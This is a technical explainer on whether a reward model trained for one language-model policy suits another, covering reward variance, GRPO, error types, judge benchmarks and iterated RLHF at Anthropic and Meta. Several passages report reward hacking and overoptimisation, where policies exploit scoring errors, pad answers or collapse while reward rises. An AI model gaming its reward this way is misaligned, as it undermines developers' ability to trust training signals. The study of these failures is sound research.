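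Every reward model improved every policy, including those from other families, but the best reward model varied by policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and the worst for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. These two policies share a pretrained model, so a difference in post-training was enough to reverse the result. For some other policies, such as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the best reward model's lead is too small to mean much.

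Variance explains only part of this. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, and it never produced the highest gold reward. On Pythia-1B, the other three reward models were almost equally accurate, and the one with the lowest variance did best.

The spread of scores also depends on how varied the policy's responses are. The four variances ranged from 0.500 to 0.644 for the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.261 to 0.336 for the Instruct version, probably because the Instruct model's responses to a prompt are more alike. A developer who moves a reward model to a heavily post-trained policy may therefore see less spread, even if the scores are just as accurate.

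### Why best-of-N can still work

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so low variance does no harm. If the policy that writes c and d produces four responses, best-of-N returns c unless all four are d, so it returns c about 94% of the time. The result is the same whether the gap between their scores is 0.01 or 1. Razin and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N, no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one, whatever the policy.

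Low reward variance could explain why Malik and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models did well in best-of-16 but badly in PPO. Those reward models may have ranked the Tulu policy's responses correctly but given them similar scores. Small score differences would also have made the KL penalty relatively strong, so this explanation overlaps with the one about score scales. Malik and colleagues did not report reward variance, so the explanation remains untested.

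Reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the scores, can produce a similar reversal. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed about equally well in best-of-N, but policies trained with two of them quickly got worse during PPO. Training curves can help distinguish the two causes. The reward model's score barely rises if the variance is too low, but if the policy is exploiting errors, the score rises while the responses get worse.

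### Does GRPO's rescaling solve the problem?

GRPO seems to offer an easy fix, because it divides the difference between each response's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. A group with two copies of c and two of d then gets credits of +1 and −1, the same as a group with two copies of a and two of b, so the 100-fold disadvantage disappears.

Rescaling also magnifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus random error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.02. Differences in true value then account for 99.8% of the variance in scores for the policy that writes a and b, but only about 6% for the policy that writes c and d. After rescaling, the second policy's updates mostly follow the errors.

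In the same paper, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model, from 57.0% to 61.2%. The division made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exactly 0 or 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In image generation, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) attributes reward hacking to this effect, because common reward models give almost identical scores to images made from the same prompt.

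Rescaling also can't create a difference where a group has none. For rewards of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update still has the form

$$g = \sigma\,\Delta s$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\Delta s$ is the difference between the average update directions for right and wrong responses. If all the responses get the same reward, $\sigma$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. In the example with two proofs, the rare proof would be missing from 99.9% of groups of eight. GRPO can therefore help when the gaps are small but reliable, but not when almost every likely response gets the same score.

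Razin and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GRPO, and the choice of reward model still mattered for some policies. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised the gold reward by 0.131 and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B by only 0.067. On the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B had been clearly the best with RLOO, but with GRPO all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to rank the reward models.

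These runs don't settle whether rescaling removes the effect of low variance. Razin and colleagues did not report the most direct test, a GRPO run with the flattened scorer. GRPO would almost entirely cancel the factor of 0.001, so the flattened scorer should train the policy about as well as the gold reward model.

The runs also sampled only two responses to each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of two scores gives credits of the same size however far apart the scores are, so the runs used little more than the order of each pair. Yet the two reward models that led to such different results on Pythia-1B both ranked 70% of its pairs correctly. They may have got different pairs wrong.

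Other researchers have tried to raise the variance directly. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes spreading out the scores in each GRPO group while preserving their order and average. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards and reports faster training. Noise that averages to zero leaves each response's expected reward unchanged, so Razin and colleagues' theorems don't explain why it would help. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying the scores did not change the results, and they warn that it also multiplies the noise.

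### Which scoring errors matter to a policy

Two reward models with the same accuracy can have very different effects because only some errors affect a given policy's training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse which responses gain probability during training. Their theory covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. As in the earlier example, a response's own contribution to its logit is its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score.

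Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and the policy writes it 1% of the time. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.44. Training pushes the policy towards each response with a strength equal to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as strong. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response first and can get stuck there for a long time.

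If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best response scores above it. The policy then moves directly towards the best response, so the error helps. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes that learning about one response has no effect on the others. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, moving towards the mediocre one may not be a problem.

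| Error in the reward model | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Usually harmless, because the response doesn't gain probability |
| A wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes | Harmless for a limited time |
| Too low a score for a mediocre response that the policy writes more often than the best one | Can speed up improvement |
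| Too high a score for a bad response, but below the best response's score | Can stall the policy if it writes the bad response often |
| A higher score for a bad response than for the best one | Can lead to reward hacking |

Most of these conditions depend on the policy's probabilities or its average score, so an error can change category when the policy changes. For example, a reward model might overrate answers that end with a long list of caveats. If the old policy almost never wrote such lists, its training would not have revealed the error. A new policy that writes them half the time could get stuck on them from the first updates. The guarantee for rare responses also weakens exponentially with training time, so it offers little reassurance for long runs.

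Shang and colleagues found the same kind of stalling in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could lead it to learn both. In some cases with an equally uneven start, however, half credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

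They also used the theory to adjust the usual accuracy measure. The adjusted measure ignores a ranking mistake if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since those responses are unlikely to gain probability. They tested it by training each of four policies with 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory helps identify which errors matter, but it doesn't yet provide a reliable way to choose a reward model.

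### More accurate judges, worse policies

Generative reward models show a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness, even when they return no score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of judge for creative writing. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories, while "Answer-Only" judges gave just the verdict. All the judges and policies came from the Qwen3 family. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on story preferences inferred from Reddit votes.

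On pairs of human-written stories, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online DPO, which repeatedly samples two new responses from the current policy and trains on the judge's choice. The table compares the best gold Elo rating each policy reached during training.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge | 95% interval |
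|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate Answer-Only judge produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals don't cover the variation between training runs, because each setting had only one run per judge.

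Checkpoints of a single Thinking judge gave a similar result. The checkpoint from step 250 agreed with the gold judge less often than the one from step 300 (79.2% versus 82.3% of the time), but it trained a better policy.

The gold judge was itself an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it may have shared some of the Answer-Only judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare stories from two of the settings, the policies trained with Answer-Only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. No people judged the stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the Answer-Only policy's best checkpoint began with the same line, so a high gold rating did not mean varied writing.

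The experiment also can't show that reasoning makes a judge a worse teacher, because the Thinking judges, which wrote out their reasoning, were trained with GRPO, while the Answer-Only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning.

Reward variance can't explain the gap directly, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice, not the size of a score. Distribution shift is a plausible cause, since Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on human-written stories but used the judges on stories from a changing policy. The judges may also have made different kinds of mistakes. A wrong verdict changes the policy more on some pairs than on others, so two judges with the same error rate can train different policies. The training code also presented each pair in both orders and discarded it if the verdicts cancelled out, so the judges could supply different pairs for training. Raychev and colleagues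 did not measure how much any of these effects contributed.

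## Testing a reward model on a new policy before training

A developer can find most transfer problems with tests that take far less compute than a full training run. The developer should first check that the reward model receives its input in the right format, because a formatting error distorts every later measurement. The next step is to measure how well the reward model scores the new policy's responses. Finally, the developer should train the policy briefly and have an independent judge compare the results.

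### Checking the interface

A reward model needs text in the same format as its training data. If the policy comes from another model family, the code must turn the policy's tokens back into plain text, remove the policy's special markers, apply the reward model's chat template (the fixed pattern of markers and line breaks that separates speakers' turns) and tokenise the result again. Passing the policy's token numbers straight to the reward model would produce nonsense, because the same number stands for different words in different vocabularies.

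The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two language models, warns that a missing newline or trailing space can significantly degrade a trained model once it is in use. To protect the policy from this, the Laguna training code rebuilds the conversation after every generation step and checks that it exactly matches the stored text. A reward model can be checked in a similar way, by rendering one conversation with both the new code and the reward model's original training code and comparing the results character by character.

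*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes how using different chat templates in training and evaluation can be mistaken for overoptimisation, because the reward rises while evaluation results fall. A formatting error rate that is zero in training and high in evaluation points to this mismatch. The guide recommends saving a hash (a short fingerprint) of the rendered template with every run and using the same rendering code for training and evaluation.

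Length limits can also make scores unreliable. The score usually comes from the last token, so a response cut off at the limit is scored mid-sentence, without the end-of-text token. The reward model's training data may not have included such text, so the score can be unpredictable. A new policy that writes longer answers will hit the old limit more often. The developer should count the cut-off responses and either raise the limit or give them all a fixed low score. The reward model's own input limit may also cut the end of a long answer or the beginning of the prompt without warning.

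Many recent policies write a long reasoning trace before the answer. If the reward model learned only from finished answers, the simplest solution is to remove the trace before scoring. The code also needs a rule for responses whose trace never ends. Scoring a sample of responses with and without the trace will show how much the trace affects their ranking.

The developer can check much of this at once by running a few hundred pairs from the reward model's own test set through the new code. If the published accuracy is 75% and the new code gets 55%, the code is probably at fault, since the reward model and the responses haven't changed.

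### Labelling the new policy's responses

The next step is to sample several responses from the new policy for each prompt, using the prompts planned for training or, for best-of-N sampling, the ones users will send.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) examines how differences in reward model accuracy translate into differences between trained policies. According to the paper's slides, adding responses to each prompt helps more than adding prompts when the budget is fixed.

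People or a separate judge model should then label pairs of responses without seeing the reward model's scores. The judge should not be the model that labelled the reward model's training data, because shared biases would make the reward model look more accurate than it is. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* warns that two popular shortcuts introduce bias: having people verify a language model's labels, and making a bad response by altering a good one.

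The resulting accuracy will rarely be high. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum on held-out preference data at 60% to 75%. Two responses from the same policy are also often harder to tell apart than responses from different models. If a second person labels some of the pairs, how often the two labelers agree gives a rough estimate of how high the accuracy could go.

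The reward model should be tested only on how well it compares responses to the same prompt, because correlation across prompts can be misleading. Suppose the policy answers easy questions well and hard ones badly, and the reward model has only learned to recognise easy questions. Its scores will correlate strongly with quality across all prompts, but it will do no better than chance at choosing between two answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) documents this problem in judges that pick the best of several responses. The paper includes no training runs, but policy-gradient methods also depend on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

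The developer can also use these samples to compute the adjusted accuracy that Shang and colleagues proposed. With one chosen response $y_c$ and one rejected response $y_r$, a pair counts as correct if

$$r(x,y_r) < \max\big\{r(x,y_c),\; \bar r(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. If the chosen response scores 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3, ordinary accuracy records a mistake. The adjusted measure forgives it if the policy averages 0.5, but not if it averages 0.2. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write, which didn't consistently help.

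### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose a reward model ranks 60% of 400 pairs correctly. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/400}$, or 0.0245, so the 95% interval is 60% ± 4.8 points (1.96 standard errors). Halving that margin would take 1,600 pairs.

Now suppose a second reward model gets 66% on a different sample of 400 pairs. Both samples contribute error, so the margin for the difference is

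$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{400} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{400}} \approx 0.067$$

The second reward model leads by 6 ± 6.7 points. The interval includes zero, so the comparison is not settled.

Scoring the same 400 pairs with both reward models helps because they face equally difficult pairs. Any pair that both get right, or both get wrong, has no effect on the difference. Say the second reward model alone is right on $b = 52$ pairs and the first alone is right on $c = 28$. The lead is still 24 pairs out of 400, or 6 points, but the margin is now

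$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{80 - 1.44}}{400} \approx 0.043$$

A lead of 6 ± 4.3 points excludes zero. Testing both reward models on the same pairs narrows the margin less if the models often disagree. If one model alone ranks 92 pairs correctly and the other alone ranks 68 correctly, the lead is still 6 points, but the margin grows to 6.2 points and the interval includes zero.

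These formulas assume independent pairs, but pairs from the same prompt usually aren't independent. If 400 pairs come from 100 prompts and the results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, they give about as much information as 250 independent pairs, and the margin of error on a 60% result grows from 4.8 to 6.1 points. Repeatedly resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs gives a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation.

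### Spread, length and format

The developer can measure reward variance without labels, after rescaling the scores as Razin and colleagues did. No threshold is established, so the measurement is most useful for comparing several reward models on the same policy. Counting the prompts whose scores barely vary also helps, because an average can hide them.

A wide spread of scores helps only if labellers prefer the higher-scoring response more often as the gap between two scores grows. If they agree with the reward model equally often at small and large gaps, the size of the gaps is mostly noise.

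The developer should also check whether scores for responses to the same prompt correlate with length, lists, headings or stock phrases such as apologies. A correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since a longer answer may be better. But if the reward model prefers the longer response in 80% of pairs and human labelers prefer it in only 55%, the policy will probably learn to pad its answers. A more direct test is the reward model's accuracy on pairs where the labelers preferred the shorter response.

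### A short pilot run

A reward model can pass all these tests and still fail in training, because training changes the responses it scores. Lambert and Calandra criticise the common assumption that a policy improves as long as its reward rises.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

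A pilot should use the same algorithm, KL penalty and prompts as the planned run, and save several checkpoints. A judge not used in training then compares each checkpoint's responses with the starting policy's on held-out prompts. Preferably, the judge comes from a different model family than the reward model and compares each pair in both orders. A win rate of 55% over 400 comparisons has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 60%, so a small pilot can detect a collapse more easily than a modest gain. Someone should also read the responses, because the RLHF Book notes that excessive training can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even when no measurement shows it.

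If the developer uses the judge to choose among many settings, they are optimising against it too, so the final comparison needs a different judge. A second pilot is also valuable, this time with a reward model trained quickly from the policy's own checkpoint on public preference data. If that reward model improves the policy and the borrowed one doesn't, the training settings probably didn't cause the failure.

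| Symptom | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 50% on the policy's responses | Interface fault, pairs too close to call, or distribution shift | Rerun the reward model's own test pairs, then check how often labellers agree. If both are fine, retrain on the new policy's responses |
| Good accuracy but flat scores | Low reward variance | Count the affected prompts. Try a method that uses only the order of scores, such as best-of-N or DPO |
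| Reward rises while independent judgement falls | Overoptimisation, or different templates in training and evaluation | Compare formatting errors. If they match, label the highest-scoring responses to find what the policy is exploiting |
| Good best-of-N results but no gain in training, and the reward barely rises | Low reward variance, a KL penalty that is too strong for the score scale, or a poor value model | Rescale the scores or lower $\beta$, start the value model from the policy's lineage, or try RLOO |
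| Good best-of-N results but no gain in training, although the reward rises | The policy has moved to responses that the reward model misjudges | Measure accuracy again on responses from the pilot's checkpoints |

### Finding the prompts where the fit is poor

A reward model may suit a policy on most prompts and fail on some. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure called SEAM, short for "seamlessness", to find the prompts where it fails. They used questions from Stack Exchange, with policies and reward models based on Llama 2. On 1,000 questions, their best reward model disagreed with human annotators about 40% of the time when comparing answers from two policies. Agreement stayed between 60.4% and 60.7% as the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

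SEAM combines how badly the reward model overrates a response with how likely the policy is to write it. For a prompt $x$, a good reference answer $y^*$ and a set of worse answers $y_i$, the definition amounts to

$$S(x) = \sum_i \pi(y_i \mid x)\,\max\big\{r(x,y_i) - r(x,y^*),\; 0\big\}$$

If the reward model scores a bad answer 2 points above the reference, that answer adds 0.2 to the sum when the policy writes it 10% of the time, but only 0.002 when the policy writes it 0.1% of the time. Despite the name, a larger sum means a worse fit.

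Nobody can list every response that fools a reward model, so Lu and colleagues tried three ways of producing the worse answers:

- SEAM-Contrast takes good answers to 30 similar but different questions.
- SEAM-GPT asks GPT-4 to write 30 answers with mistakes.
- SEAM-Adv uses automated attacks that alter text until the reward model overrates it.

To avoid penalising long answers, they also replaced each probability with its logarithm divided by the answer's length. This makes the scores negative, so the lowest ones mark the worst prompts. The formula used in practice partly contradicts the definition, because an answer with a length-adjusted log-probability of −9 counts five times as much as an equally overrated one at −1.8, although the policy is far less likely to write it.

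The measure was still useful. Removing the 20% of training prompts with the lowest scores improved PPO's results by 4.5%, while removing 20% at random made no significant difference. SEAM-GPT worked best. SEAM-Adv worked worst, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the unnatural text that its attacks produce. In a separate test, the benefit peaked when they removed about 40% of the prompts and then declined. They also tried keeping the difficult prompts and adding related training data for both models, which worked about as well as adding data for every prompt.

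SEAM only ranks prompts relative to one another, with no threshold for an acceptable score, and it needs a good reference answer for each prompt. It may also partly measure how difficult prompts are in general. When Lu and colleagues compared three pairings of policy and reward model, 64% to 72% of the lowest-scoring prompts were the same, compared with the 20% expected by chance. All the models came from the Llama 2 family, and each reward model started from a fine-tuned policy, so the experiments did not test how well SEAM detects a mismatch between families.

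### Benchmarks that predict training better

A developer with many candidates can't run a pilot for each, so a benchmark that predicts training results would be valuable. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to design one for mathematics. They began with a direct measure of overoptimisation. As best-of-N selects from more responses, let $f$ be the curve of true reward and $g$ the curve of the reward model's own score, both plotted against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Then

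$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d) - g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}$$

where $k$ is the largest value of $d$ in the experiment. A value of zero means the two curves coincide. If $f(d) = d(1 - 0.2d)$ and $g(d) = d(1 - 0.1d)$, then $\gamma$ is about 0.24 at $k = 2.4$, roughly the value for best-of-1,024.

Across 14 public reward models, $\gamma$ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But measuring it takes over 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would predict it. They compared 16 designs, including these:

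| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Share of variation in $\gamma$ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 3% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 21% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 94% |
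| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The first design follows the mathematics part of the original RewardBench. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for solutions that GPT-4o rewrote step by step, so a reward model could score well by using differences in length or style. The better designs made correct and wrong solutions look alike and used several of each. A public benchmark needs responses from many models because it must work for many policies, but a developer with one policy can sample responses from that policy.

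The design that predicted $\gamma$ closely was not the best predictor of PPO results. It explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues extended their approach to code and safety, but tested it there only with best-of-N.

For generative reward models, Lai and colleagues propose checking the reasons as well as the verdicts. Such a model may pick the better response to an upset user because it contains a bulleted list, when it is actually better because it is more empathetic. Their "fidelity score" counts a verdict only if it is correct and the written reason matches a reference explanation. On one benchmark, RRM-32B, the reward model that had made the policy collapse, got 74.7% of verdicts right but had a fidelity score of 30.6%. Qwen3-14B got 74.1% of verdicts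 right and had a fidelity score of 44.5%.

Fidelity scores correlated with the policies' results after training at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models and one policy, and the collapsed run may account for much of the correlation. The method also can't assess an ordinary reward model, because it doesn't output reasons.

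Even a benchmark that predicts PPO results better than others may predict them only weakly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the reward models' results after PPO, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two earlier benchmarks.

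## Retraining on the new policy's responses

When a reward model scores a new policy's responses inaccurately, the standard remedy is to have people compare some of those responses and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. The fix is temporary because the policy changes again as it trains on the new scores. Developers therefore repeat the process, an approach called iterated or online RLHF.

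### The loop and its choices

Suppose a developer has a set of old comparisons, $\mathcal{D}_0$, and a new fine-tuned policy, $\pi_0$. Round $k$ of the loop has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$. Adding a few other checkpoints makes the pairs more varied, which helps because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike.
2. Ask people to pick the better response in each pair, which produces the new comparisons $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_k$. A judge model is cheaper but passes its own mistakes on to the reward model. The instructions to labellers should change as little as possible, so that old and new labels don't contradict each other.
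3. Combine the old and new comparisons into $\mathcal{D}_k = \mathcal{D}_0 \cup \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_1 \cup \dots \cup \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_k$. Using only $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_k$ would match the latest policy better and make training cheaper, but it would throw away labels that the developer has already paid for.
4. Train a new reward model, $r_k$, on $\mathcal{D}_k$. Going back to the same starting model each time, instead of continuing from $r_{k-1}$, keeps old errors from carrying over. A developer who had borrowed a reward model can also switch to a starting model from the new policy's lineage at this point, which requires no extra labels.
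5. Train the policy with $r_k$, starting from either $\pi_0$ or $\pi_{k-1}$. Starting from $\pi_0$ repeats some work, but it also discards any bad habits that the policy learned from $r_{k-1}$.

After each round, held-out comparisons of the latest policy's responses show how accurate the reward model still is. An independent judge can show whether another round is worthwhile.

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version with one new prompt and two new responses per round. It fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far by solving

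$$r^{(t+1)} = \arg\min_{r} \big\{ \ell(r, \mathcal{D}^{(t)}) - \alpha\, J^{\star}(r; \pi_{\text{cal}}) \big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, $J^{\star}$ measures how well the best policy could do under $r$, and $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is a fixed policy that sets the zero point of the scores. The second term favours reward models that score some response very highly, so the policy tries kinds of response that nobody has compared yet. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary loop.

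The same loop also applies outside general chat. In *LLM-Auction* (2025), a method for placing adverts in language models' responses, the reward model learns from users' reactions to the deployed policy, and the policy then learns from the updated reward model.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic used the loop to train an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good responses. A trained policy writes such responses, so comparing them should supply the missing data.

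Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They made 44,000 comparisons with the initial assistant, 52,000 with a version that used best-of-N sampling, and 22,000 with policies trained by reinforcement learning. During the last stage, about five weeks long, Anthropic updated the models roughly once a week. Each time, it mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy from their original starting points. It often showed crowdworkers several checkpoints at once, partly to keep the responses varied.

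Bai and colleagues measured the effect of fresh data by training two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from comparisons collected with the initial assistant, and the other from an even mix of all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. The amount of data was the same, so it can't explain the result. But the policies' training prompts also differed, because they came partly from each reward model's dataset. Crowdworkers probably also got better at the task during the project, which would have made the later labels more reliable.

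Even after training on fresh comparisons, the final reward model was less accurate on the new responses than on the old ones. Trained on all three sources, it ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly for the initial assistant, 70% for best-of-N and 67% for the trained policies. Two good responses are harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones, so a developer who retrains for a stronger policy should expect lower accuracy than the old reward model had on the old policy.

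The final reward model also overestimated how much the policy improved during training. Much of this error came from the earlier turns of the conversations. In training, the policy wrote one reply to a conversation that other models had produced, but when crowdworkers compared policies, those policies had written all the earlier replies as well. Fresh comparisons for a chat model should therefore come from conversations with the new policy, not just from new replies to old conversations.

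Changing only the model's size was less of a problem. Nearly all the comparisons involved 52-billion-parameter models, but reward models trained on this data also improved policies more than fifty times smaller, though training those policies was less stable.

### Llama 2 and outside reward models

Meta ran the loop on a much larger scale for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators usually saw responses from two variants of the chat model, sampled at different temperatures (temperature controls randomness). Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch and used them to compare its own reward models with outside ones. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

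| Scorer | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 |
| Open Assistant's public reward model | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4, asked to pick the better response | 58.6 | 58.1 | Not tested |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 |
| Meta's safety reward model | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 |

The two public reward models did fairly well on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons but were close to chance on Meta's. Part of that drop is unrelated to transfer, because Meta's comparisons were harder. Meta's own helpfulness reward model scored about 9 points lower on them than on Anthropic's, while the public models scored 14 points lower. The difference of about 5 points could come from unfamiliar responses, Meta's annotation guidelines, or the greater size of Meta's reward models.

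Meta also trained its reward models on public comparisons of other models' responses. It found no sign that these comparisons did harm, and kept them in the hope that a broader dataset would make the reward models harder to exploit. This somewhat supports keeping $\mathcal{D}_0$ even when its responses come from a different policy.

The policy can get worse if a developer relies too heavily on the latest data. Meta trained early versions of its chat model on the best responses from the immediately preceding version, and the third version became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions largely fixed the problem.

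### A production reward model one month later

Meta later used the loop for a social chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the chatbot, which users can turn into characters they design. The policies and the main reward models all started from Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected up to a certain date, then tested it on earlier and later batches. In the comparisons below, annotators judged the last response in an existing conversation. The numbers are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

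| Last batch in the training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 67.2 |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 | 72.0 |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

A reward model was right 55% to 62% of the time on batches collected after its training data. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to between 72% and 74%. The drop was just as clear on comparisons from annotators' own chats with the characters, where accuracy was 50% to 55% on later batches and 63% to 67% once the training data included them.

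Training on three more batches of comparisons improved accuracy only slightly on old data, from 72.5% to 74.2% on the September comparisons. Accuracy on all data rose from 65.2% to 74.6%, so most of that improvement came from covering batches that the earlier reward models had not seen.

Other things besides the policy also changed between batches. The conversations came partly from user traffic, which shifted over time. Meta revised the questions it asked annotators, and the chatbot gained the ability to generate images. Some pairs contained rewritten responses or responses from a pool of models, instead of samples from the latest policy. Meta kept the annotation guidelines largely the same, but adjusted them after the chatbot's twelfth version used too many emojis.

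In the table, the September reward model lost about 15 points in the first month and then stayed at roughly the same level. If gradual changes in the policy had been the main cause, it should have kept getting worse on later batches. The drop looks more like the result of differences in the batches' prompts or annotation. A developer needs recent comparisons either way, but the table doesn't show how much accuracy a reward model loses from a change of policy alone.

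In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of the prompts, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and one on conversations with older versions. In a test on live users, the policy trained on recent conversations led to 10.6% more use among people who used the chatbot at all, and a 1.6% increase in a measure of how regularly people used it. This fits Anthropic's finding that old conversations can mislead training even when the final responses are new.

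Regular retraining did not prevent overoptimisation within a round. On user conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On Meta's internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, use among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta then set a target of 60% and a limit of 65% for the win rate on user conversations, and the next three versions did better.

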